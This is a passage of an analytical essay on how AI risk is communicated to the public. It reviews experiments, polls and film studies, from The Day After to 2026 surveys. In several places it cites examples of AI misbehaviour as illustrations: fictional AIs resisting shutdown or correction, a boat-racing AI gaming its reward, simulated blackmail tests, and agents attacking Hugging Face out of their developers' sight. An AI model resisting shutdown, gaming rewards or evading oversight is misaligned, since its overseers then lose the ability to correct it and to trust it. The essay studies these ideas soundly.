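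In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender list harms they think people are neglecting, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They dismiss the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 as toothless, and complain that these hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real harms. They argue that the companies justify this posturing with research reports that steer regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

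Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason, which has turned out to be wrong. Their argument about present harms still holds, because a wrongful arrest does the same harm whether or not the software behind it can reason.

Proponents of the distraction argument differ over who distracts whom. UW Newsroom's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists and blames both "spotlight-seeking luminaries" and the reporters who invite their predictions. An essay in Noema raises the concern that regulators, the public and other AI researchers are being distracted. Coverage could distract one of these groups without distracting another. For example, a story about Hinton might leave an ordinary reader as worried about deepfakes as before but lead a legislator to abandon a bill on them.

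### Five headlines and three questions

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses for each study, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. This makes it harder for researchers to pick a flattering result afterwards and present it as what they were looking for.

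One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They later realised that this question combined several judgements. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe but almost certainly won't has no obvious way to answer it. In Study 2, they therefore asked how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, they used all three measures, which they called capability, likelihood and impact.

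The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| AI's capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability for present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
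| AI's capability for present harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability for present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in 20 tests of headlines with no effect would still produce a significant result. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably appear significant even if none of the effects were real. An adjusted p-value is larger, to account for the number of tests. The rise of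 0.31 in capability for existential harm, for example, is significant before the adjustment but not after it.

Of the seven results for present harms, six are increases, but only one of those is significant after adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but ignoring the result for that reason would be a mistake, since 0.049 would have been practically the same evidence. The fall is also somewhat plausible psychologically, because a biased hiring program may look minor to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity.

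Study 3 used the same question as Study 2 but found a small rise instead of a fall. The simplest explanation is that the fall was partly or wholly due to chance. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so there could still be a real effect only in Britain.

Finding no significant fall is weak evidence alone, because a small or careless experiment could miss a real one. Study 3's size makes the result more convincing. Based on its p-values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings of present harm is unlikely, so if the headlines distracted these readers at all, the effect was probably very small.

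The rise in Study 1 suggests that alarm about one danger from AI can increase alarm about another. Similarly, Brodeur and colleagues found that news about AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. These results are reassuring for anyone worried that attention to one AI risk reduces concern about others, but they also suggest that readers may not distinguish between the risks.

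People in Study 3 thought existential harm less likely than present harm, which is reasonable, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. The impact result is hard to take literally, because few people can believe that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than misinformation or lost jobs. Participants may have been rating how seriously they took each subject, in which case the question measured something vaguer than impact.

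The experiments also measured concern after participants had read a few headlines in one sitting. They could not show whether readers gradually lose interest in deepfakes over three years of "godfather of AI warns" headlines, or whether anyone had learned how an AI system might come to pursue the wrong goal.

### Attention in newsrooms and governments

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts the finding as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from AI's present harms. It leaves open whether such talk affects funding, regulation and the choice of experts. Participants in the experiment did not have to choose between headlines, but newspapers have limited front-page space, so a story about Hinton may displace one about a wrongful arrest.

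In the 27-country content analysis, existential risk received far less coverage than societal risks such as job losses and fraud. Stories about existential risk are therefore unlikely to have crowded present harms out of the news, though they may have displaced other stories on particular days, such as after the extinction statement of May 2023.

It is harder to tell whether talk of existential risk crowded present harms out of politics. Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument for this into two claims. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now.

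The researchers found little evidence that worry about existential risk drives AI investment or distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. These objections are fair, but they don't rule out distraction. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on existential risk for years.

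International summits are a better example of a real trade-off. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, safety was a focus at the 2023 and 2024 summits, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. The article welcomed the change because resources were limited, but insisted that policymakers still needed to understand the existential threat. Time at a two-day meeting is limited, so discussing one danger leaves less time for others. The shift in Paris also shows that existential risk can be the topic that gets less attention.

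Some members of the public also weigh AI risk against other priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the extinction statement, and many said that other threats were more imminent. These people had heard the warning and ranked it below their existing concerns, so it had not distracted them from those concerns.

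### Warnings with a reply attached

An earlier experiment, in the University of Delaware master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), examined what happens when an article contains both a warning and a reassurance. It used versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions. A "social progress" version described benefits such as better medical treatment, and a "Pandora's box" version, named after the same idea of runaway technology that appeared in nuclear news, described dangers. Other students read both sets of passages or neither. The questionnaire was completed by 176 students.

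Neither frame alone had a significant effect on any outcome. Students who read both felt more hopeful and enthusiastic, perhaps because an article that also covered the dangers seemed more trustworthy about the benefits. But the thesis reports more than 30 statistical tests, and one or two would probably have been significant by chance. No one checked that the students had read the article.

The Pandora's box version warned that insurers might raise their fees when customers seemed depressed, and that employers might give bored staff more work. Both dangers come from people using the software as they intend. Despite its name, this version also had very little to do with technology running out of control, so the experiment is poor evidence about how readers respond to warnings that AI could escape human control.

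*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more direct test by AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In four polls, about 570 Americans in total estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of 11 arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When the group removed the counterarguments for its main poll of 500 people, 20 percent (100 people) raised their estimate and 15 percent (75 people) lowered it. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to seven would occur by chance about once in 80 tries, and one at least as uneven as 100 to 75 about once in 14. The fall in the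 small poll is therefore better evidence of a real change than the rise in the large one.

This isn't a reason for reporters to leave out the counterarguments. A reader who lowers an estimate after hearing a good objection is reasoning well. It would be a problem if people lowered it merely because an objection existed, as they seem to have done when newspapers presented two sides on the MMR vaccine. One reader of the post suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which would help show whether people were weighing the objections or just noticing them.

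Many people seem not to have weighed the arguments very closely. One of the 11 arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was among the worst at raising estimates of catastrophe, as it should have been, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling, then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. People's estimates also depended on whether they answered with a slider, buttons or a text box.

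The argument from expert opinion came last. This seems to conflict with the expectation that "leading scientists are worried" will persuade the public, but the figure used in the argument may explain the result. According to the argument, experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5 percent. The median estimate in the polls was 11 percent, so, as another reader pointed out, many people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. The argument would then have made them less worried by giving them accurate information.

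The arguments that most raised readers' estimates of AI risk described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI agents with their own goals, which are much closer to Hinton's warning, were less effective. This fits the suspicion that people find misuse easier to understand than misalignment. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main poll, and the group called its own work "small and scrappy", so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

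### What people say would make them act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

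Forcing a choice prevents people from rating everything highly, but it also makes the scores relative. Someone who found all 18 messages moving would still have to call some of them the worst, so a low score doesn't show that a message failed.

The jobs theme came first, followed by children, and existential risk came last. The researchers' summary describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but their results put it fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The weapons theme, which concerned the familiar danger of a weapon in the wrong hands, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people did not reject every message about mass death.

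Three messages are weak evidence about a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one odd message, in which somebody called AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, people chose mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A single badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way, although the researchers reported that theme mattered more than style.

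They suggested that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they have not experienced. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledged having no direct evidence that any of them applied to AI. The test also took place before the Hugging Face attack, which horrified the Engagious focus groups and gave them a concrete example of loss of control.

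People are not very good at predicting what will make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Yet jobs came first in a test of what would get people to sign a petition.

The test can help a campaigner choose a slogan, but it doesn't show which message leaves people better informed. A warning about children and chatbots could win more signatures than an account of the boat in the lagoon without teaching anyone about misalignment. Trippenbach and colleagues are fairly open about this. They hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to independent audits and compulsory testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks. But they admit that politicians might impose only age limits.

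### A test of what people know

Very few tests of messages about AI measure whether people understand AI better afterwards. One exception is a pilot survey in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate social issues, asked 250 people how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, such as "AI is only as good as the data it is given". Each person then read one of five short definitions, all describing AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and rated the statements again.

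Scores improved, and 21 percent of people said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions also made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious. One of them called AI a computer process for identifying patterns and didn't mention consciousness.

Part of the improvement came from the test's design, because one of the nine statements was that AI is "designed to search for patterns in data", which people had just read in the definition. Everyone read some definition, so there was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without reading one. The institute also counted the idea that AI can reason as humans do as a misconception, which was easier to defend before 2023 than it is now.

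A definition based on patterns would not help readers understand the boat either, because they can know that AI learns from data and still not know why a program would circle a lagoon to collect points. The institute's larger experiments, with 7,867 people, focused on bias, not loss of control. Researchers could run a similar test for misalignment by describing the boat to only one of two groups, then asking both what might go wrong with an AI told to cut a hospital's waiting list. Someone who understood misalignment would see that the AI might remove patients from the list without treating them.

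### Big bang, low bar

Critics who call extinction a distraction usually also think it is too speculative to deserve much attention. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found CSER, thinks they dismiss it far too easily. Price and Connelly (2023) made an early version of this argument against the Nature editorial in *Nature and the Machines*. Price (2024) expanded it into a general complaint about public debate in *Big bang, low bar*.

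His rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room investigates many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Each sets its standard of proof by which mistake would be worse. Dismissing a real risk of extinction would be about the worst mistake possible, so people who want to set the risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want to examine it.

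Price uses commercial aviation to suggest a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. Even a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

The comparison is weak because a flight is a clear unit and AI has no obvious equivalent. One in 10 million per model released would be a very different standard from one in 10 million per century. But the argument can still hold despite a large error. If the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be one in 20,000, or 500 times Price's limit.

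A reader who mostly trusts a sceptic still shouldn't treat the risk as zero. Suppose the reader is 95 percent sure that LeCun is right and the risk is zero, and gives a 5 percent chance to the view that it is 5 percent. The reader should put the risk at 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. To dismiss it altogether, the reader would have to be almost certain that the worried experts were wrong, and the Nature editorial contained no argument strong enough to justify that.

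Under such a rule, anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. Price replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, and that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. His reply works as long as the estimates are informative. Field found that many AI experts barely knew the main argument for the risk, which justifies trusting their estimates less but not treating the probability as zero.

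The MMR scare shows a weakness in the slogan. Wakefield's claim also described a serious harm, so a parent who applied a low bar might have refused the vaccine to be safe. That would have been a mistake, because measles is dangerous too. The low bar justified checking whether the vaccine caused autism, which researchers did, but not refusing the vaccine.

A precaution is worth taking if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than its cost. A ban that barely reduced the risk of extinction might be worse than a cheap test that reduced it more. Precautions can also create new dangers, for instance by concentrating control of AI in a few governments. "Big bang, low bar" is a reason to look into a risk, but people need to know how the harm would happen before they can choose a remedy.

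A large danger is not necessarily an urgent one. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, pointed out that if the statement's signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. This was a good challenge to the company executives who signed, but a weaker reason for delay because, as Price notes, early decisions about a technology can limit later choices. The argument has also become less convincing since the Hugging Face attack.

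Price wants the same people and institutions to deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks, and he calls the quarrel between the two camps itself a distraction. His rule gives an editor good reason to run a story about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, but not to write a headline that implies the chance is 95 percent.

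## Films and science fiction as the setting for AI risk

Price asks people to investigate a possible catastrophe long before anyone has shown that it is likely. They may be less willing to do so when it sounds like the plot of *The Terminator*.

Complaints about Hollywood and AI tend to mix up three things. Watching a film may change what people believe. A reporter may use a film to introduce or illustrate a story about a real danger, as the Independent did with *Transcendence*. And an editor or producer may place a serious warning among celebrity items, or on a talk show between an actor and a band. Studies of cinema audiences are a poor guide to the second and third, because glancing at a photograph of a metal skeleton is a much briefer experience than watching a two-hour film about one.

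### Nuclear war in Kansas

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, ABC's television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that both sides of the nuclear weapons debate expected the film to move the public. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would bring them recruits, and conservatives feared it would cause hysteria. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and doctors in one campaign group cleared their schedules for the next day.

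The telephone hotlines stayed mostly quiet. A George Washington University poll found that support for the freeze movement was the same after the broadcast as before. Time reported another poll in which more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and fewer thought war likely. Support for the freeze had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had already put it as high as eight in ten.

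A television news programme followed two politically active families. The Levys, who favoured deterrence, called the film propaganda, while the Bartons, who favoured a freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people. The families agreed on the film's argument, and neither changed its opinion.

Polls about policy missed some of the changes in attitude that followed the broadcast of *The Day After*. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports surveys of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and felt less able to help prevent one. But they were more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

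Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity and controversy had contributed. This is plausible, although other Cold War news in those weeks could have had the same effect. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the coverage around a film can affect people who never see it.

*The Day After* showed in detail what nuclear bombs would do, but left it unclear who was to blame for the war. The film-makers gave up military cooperation rather than blame the Soviet Union, and dropped a reference to American missiles in Europe. Reagan's communications director, David Gergen, complained that the film did not address the question "how do you prevent such a catastrophe?" He was defending a policy, but the complaint was reasonable. Freeze campaigners saw the film as an argument for a freeze. It left Reagan "greatly depressed",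 and he saw it as an argument for deterrence and faster research on missile defence. A frightening film about AI could also leave everyone with the remedy they already preferred.

### A new ice age in Norwich

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, the 2004 disaster film that CBS used for its segment on global warming, melting ice shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on a sudden ice age. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and after they saw the film.

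Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, a small increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation. About 26 percent of people became more concerned, 12 percent became less concerned and 61 percent gave the same answer as before. But people's average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

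Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and species loss, though the film is about neither. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI, alarm also spread to other topics.

The film did teach most of its audience a mechanism. When asked what had caused the sudden change in the story, 83 percent chose the film's explanation, fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic. Only 30 percent chose greenhouse gases, which a government could do something about, and 16 percent chose damage to the ozone layer. This suggests that viewers can follow how a disaster unfolds without learning what would prevent it, although some who knew about greenhouse gases may have left them out because the question was about the plot.

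Nearly 44 percent said they would do more about climate change. A month later the researchers held focus groups with 11 of the viewers. Some reported recycling more, and one admitted that the feelings had faded with everyday life. Another complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if it had been clear about this.

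A larger German study found the same odd combination. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) questioned 1,118 cinemagoers in six cities before and after the film. Afterwards, they thought climate change was less likely but were more willing to act on it. Perhaps they had begun to picture climate change as the frozen hemisphere shown in the film, and judged that unlikely.

American results were more favourable to the film. Anthony Leiserowitz's article *The Day After Tomorrow*, named after the film, describes three national surveys, one before the film's release and two after. In these surveys, 83 percent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. Viewers were also more convinced that global warming was real and more supportive of policies against it.

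People who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz controlled for demographics and politics, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. In Norwich, only 5 percent said they had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, so self-selection may have been modest. The European studies avoided this problem by questioning the same people twice, but they had no comparison group that saw a different film.

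American viewers were also more likely to believe that global warming could cause a new ice age. Reusswig and colleagues classed that as very improbable or false, but thought scientists could not rule out a shutdown of the Atlantic current. The film made both ideas more believable, and viewers could not tell from the film alone which one was credible.

Leiserowitz described the film's influence as "social impact at scale". About a tenth of Americans saw it, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point.

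### Killer robots and their fans

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of drawing on fears from films. Paul Scharre, a defence writer quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether a reminder of science fiction changed people's answers about autonomous weapons, and described the results for Good Authority. Half the respondents first said which science fiction films and series they had seen, then answered questions about the weapons. The other half did this in the reverse order. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

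Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the keenest fans were even more opposed when the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter called the effect among fans strong but gave no figure for it in their article.

The result for fans is less certain than the result for all respondents. People become science fiction fans by choice, so fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The researchers controlled the order of the questions, but an effect that appears only in a small subgroup is more likely to be due to chance. The reminder was also mild, since most Americans probably think of the Terminator as soon as anyone mentions armed robots, whatever the survey asked first.

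In a separate survey, Carpenter found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". The phrase did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign, so editors may respond to a film reference more than their readers do.

Few people in Young and Carpenter's survey mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears. They gave moral and tactical reasons instead.

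### Easier to imagine, easier to dismiss

Fiction could affect people's beliefs about AI in opposite directions. A familiar story makes a scenario easier to picture, which can make it seem more likely (the availability heuristic). But people who think of a scenario as fiction have a reason not to worry about it.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) tried to separate what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what would probably happen.

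Participants easily described bad futures, often taken straight from a film. One student's entire answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague or modest, such as a better robot vacuum cleaner. Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Another participant said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Of the eight who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven still mentioned it.

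However, most of them thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they typically put such disasters 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom. Vicsek and Pinter suggested that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble a film plot. Engagious acknowledged the resemblance in its focus-group script, presumably to prevent this.

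The interviews make the idea plausible but don't test it. A test would require giving people two versions of the same danger, only one of which resembled a film. The interviews also lacked a comparison group of students who had grown up without *The Terminator*, so films may not be the main reason why bad futures were easier to describe. Disasters may simply be easier to describe than contentment.

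The Norwich results fit both halves of the theory, since people left the film more worried about climate change but thought it less likely to affect them. The film would therefore appear to have worked if researchers measured only worry, but to have backfired if they measured only perceived likelihood.

In the later Budapest interviews, students relied less on films because many had used ChatGPT or similar tools. Some thought that using these tools showed how much the films exaggerated. Others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently. All the interviews took place before the Hugging Face attack.

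A film can also leave people feeling better informed than they are. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and others, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role reported a clearer understanding of humanoids than people who watched a different film. Because the robot was a scripted character, their sense of clarity does not show that they knew more about real machines.

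### Films in news stories

A reporter who mentions a film saves space because readers already know the story, but the film may take the place of an explanation. For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) collected 196 British newspaper articles that mentioned existential risk from AI in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Most mentioned the risk only in passing.

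She then analysed five articles in detail. They typically quoted somebody influential on the risk and then changed the subject, with little explanation of how the harm would happen. One, from the Daily Mail, said killer robots were no longer "a sci-fi dystopia" and listed famous people, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates. A Guardian opinion piece used *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* as good and bad examples of how to think about AI.

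Horváthová chose the five to cover a range of views, so they cannot show how often newspapers leave out the mechanism. She said she opposed talk of distant AI catastrophes and had begun the project because she thought the press was too fond of it. Her definition of existential risk included autonomous weapons as well as machines taking control, so her own research repeats the confusion between misuse and misalignment.

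The Daily Mail article used sensational words like "sinister" and "monstrous", but readers could still find a fair illustration of misalignment in it. It included the paper clip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips harms people because they are in the way of making more.

Like reporters, AI companies sometimes use films to describe AI. Horváthová notes that when OpenAI launched a more lifelike voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, Sam Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI assistant. A company that promotes its product with science fiction has little basis for objecting when its critics also use it.

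Films sometimes lead people to better information. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher than usual from ten days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* to 19 days after. Two organisations that waited for the release to launch their pages missed the first week of extra interest. The traffic figures show that people looked for information, but they don't measure what people understood. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006) describes how scientists used a plainly fictional film to introduce a well-founded argument.

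Reporters can also focus on how a film affects its audience instead of the risk it depicts. Before *The Day After* aired, according to Overpeck, reporters paid more attention to whether it would traumatise viewers than to the science behind its picture of nuclear war. The morning after the broadcast, many reports led with distraught viewers, even when they went on to describe as many calm ones. A reporter covering a film about AI could easily do the same, writing about frightened audiences without asking whether the plot could happen.

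### What HAL gets right

In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022), 25 scholars described the stories about AI that they thought dominated public discussion. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These were the scholars' impressions, not a count of stories. The scholars complained of evil machines, robots with human bodies, and plots that leave out the people who designed the system.

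Most interviewees in 2020 also thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. One said that human-level AI was not something "we can realistically expect to reach". That judgement has held up poorly, though their criticism of the plots has held up better.

HAL is the most useful of these characters for explaining alignment. One of the scientists pointed out that HAL puts the mission ahead of the crew's lives, and called this "an error of specification from a software standpoint". HAL also kills to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the mission once disconnected. Hawking took a similar argument from Omohundro, and Anthropic's simulated blackmail tests used a similar scenario.

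The autopilot in *WALL-E* is another good example. It keeps humanity in space because it is still obeying a centuries-old order never to return to Earth, not because it is angry with anyone. The people who gave the order didn't plan for Earth becoming habitable again, and the autopilot resists the captain when he tries to correct it.

In *Terminator 2*, a military computer called Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. The film is right that a system might resist being switched off, but it misleadingly makes self-awareness the turning point. An AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went wrong without becoming self-aware when it circled a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. People who expect the danger to start with self-awareness may ignore a system that already scores well by doing the wrong thing.

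Experts disagree about how fast AI could become dangerous, so a sudden change is not absurd. But the change would be a jump in ability, and a system can become much more capable without becoming conscious or changing its goal.

Treating malice as the danger is a worse mistake because it suggests the wrong remedy. If machines were dangerous because they hated people, building them without emotions might help. But removing emotions would not stop a system that is good at building dams from flooding an anthill in the process.

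Robot bodies make the danger of AI look easy to spot. A person can run away from an armed robot or lock it in a room. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies and did their damage through computer networks, where their developers had trouble seeing what they were doing. A photograph of a metal skeleton would not suit a story about that attack, though it is hard to think of an image that would.

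Leaving out the designers may be the least noticed fault. A film about a machine against humanity spends little time on the engineers who chose what to reward the machine for, the managers who set the release date or the regulators who decided whether to ask for tests, even though these are the people whose decisions could prevent the harm.

A reporter who wants to use a film could say which part of it applies. For example:

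An AI system might resist being switched off, as HAL does in *2001*, because that would stop it from finishing its task. It could do this without hating anyone or being conscious.

That is only slightly longer than calling the danger "Terminator-style", and it explains something.

### A warning beside the entertainment

The closest example in these studies to a serious warning in an entertainment setting is the live 90-minute programme ABC broadcast immediately after the film *The Day After*. Carl Sagan joined a panel with Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and three others. The presenter, Ted Koppel, began by assuring viewers that Kansas City, Chicago and Moscow were still standing. Kissinger called the film "simple-minded".

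Audience questions took up the last third. Overpeck describes the questioners as calm and well informed, and several had taken notes. They were hardly typical, since people willing to question former cabinet members on live television probably know more than most. Nobody compared viewers who stayed for the discussion with those who stopped watching before it.

Overpeck rightly finds Koppel's reassurance a little silly, but the viewer in Norwich who wanted to know where the truth ended was asking for something similar. A panel straight after a film can explain which parts are real while viewers still remember them. Another Norwich viewer guessed that the same film from the BBC, with a narrator, would have made people wonder how serious the threat was. This suggests that some people judge a warning by the kind of programme it appears in.

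None of these studies tests the effect of juxtaposition itself. The cinema surveys did not compare the film with the same information presented without it. Young and Carpenter varied only a label and the order of questions, and the Budapest interviews did not vary anything. The results therefore do not show whether Hinton's argument is less convincing when a comedian introduces it, or whether the superintelligence statement seemed less serious in a headline about Harry and Meghan.

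A direct test would use one recorded interview in which Hinton explains why an AI might seek control. Researchers would randomly assign people to see it in a news bulletin or on a talk show between appearances by two film stars, with or without a clip from *The Terminator*. They would measure both understanding and worry, then repeat the measurements a month later, because at least one Norwich viewer's concern had faded within a month.

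Even a well-run experiment of this kind could underestimate the talk show's influence. Everyone in the experiment would have to watch, but at home, people who skip news about AI might see Hinton only because they had tuned in for the film stars.

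## What the public believes about AI risk and AI scientists

By autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and nearly three-quarters were concerned that it could threaten human survival. The polls are much less clear about which danger people have in mind, or whether warnings from Hinton and other famous people influenced their views.

### What Americans said in 2026

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a view held by 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported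 that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. All five found more people negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap depended on the wording. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the option of being equally concerned and excited. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

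Roser left out polls that rely on online volunteers because they can be badly inaccurate. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 percent did. YouGov, which supplies many of the figures on AI and extinction, also polls volunteers. It weights their answers to match the population, but its figures are probably a better guide to changes over time than to the exact level of concern.

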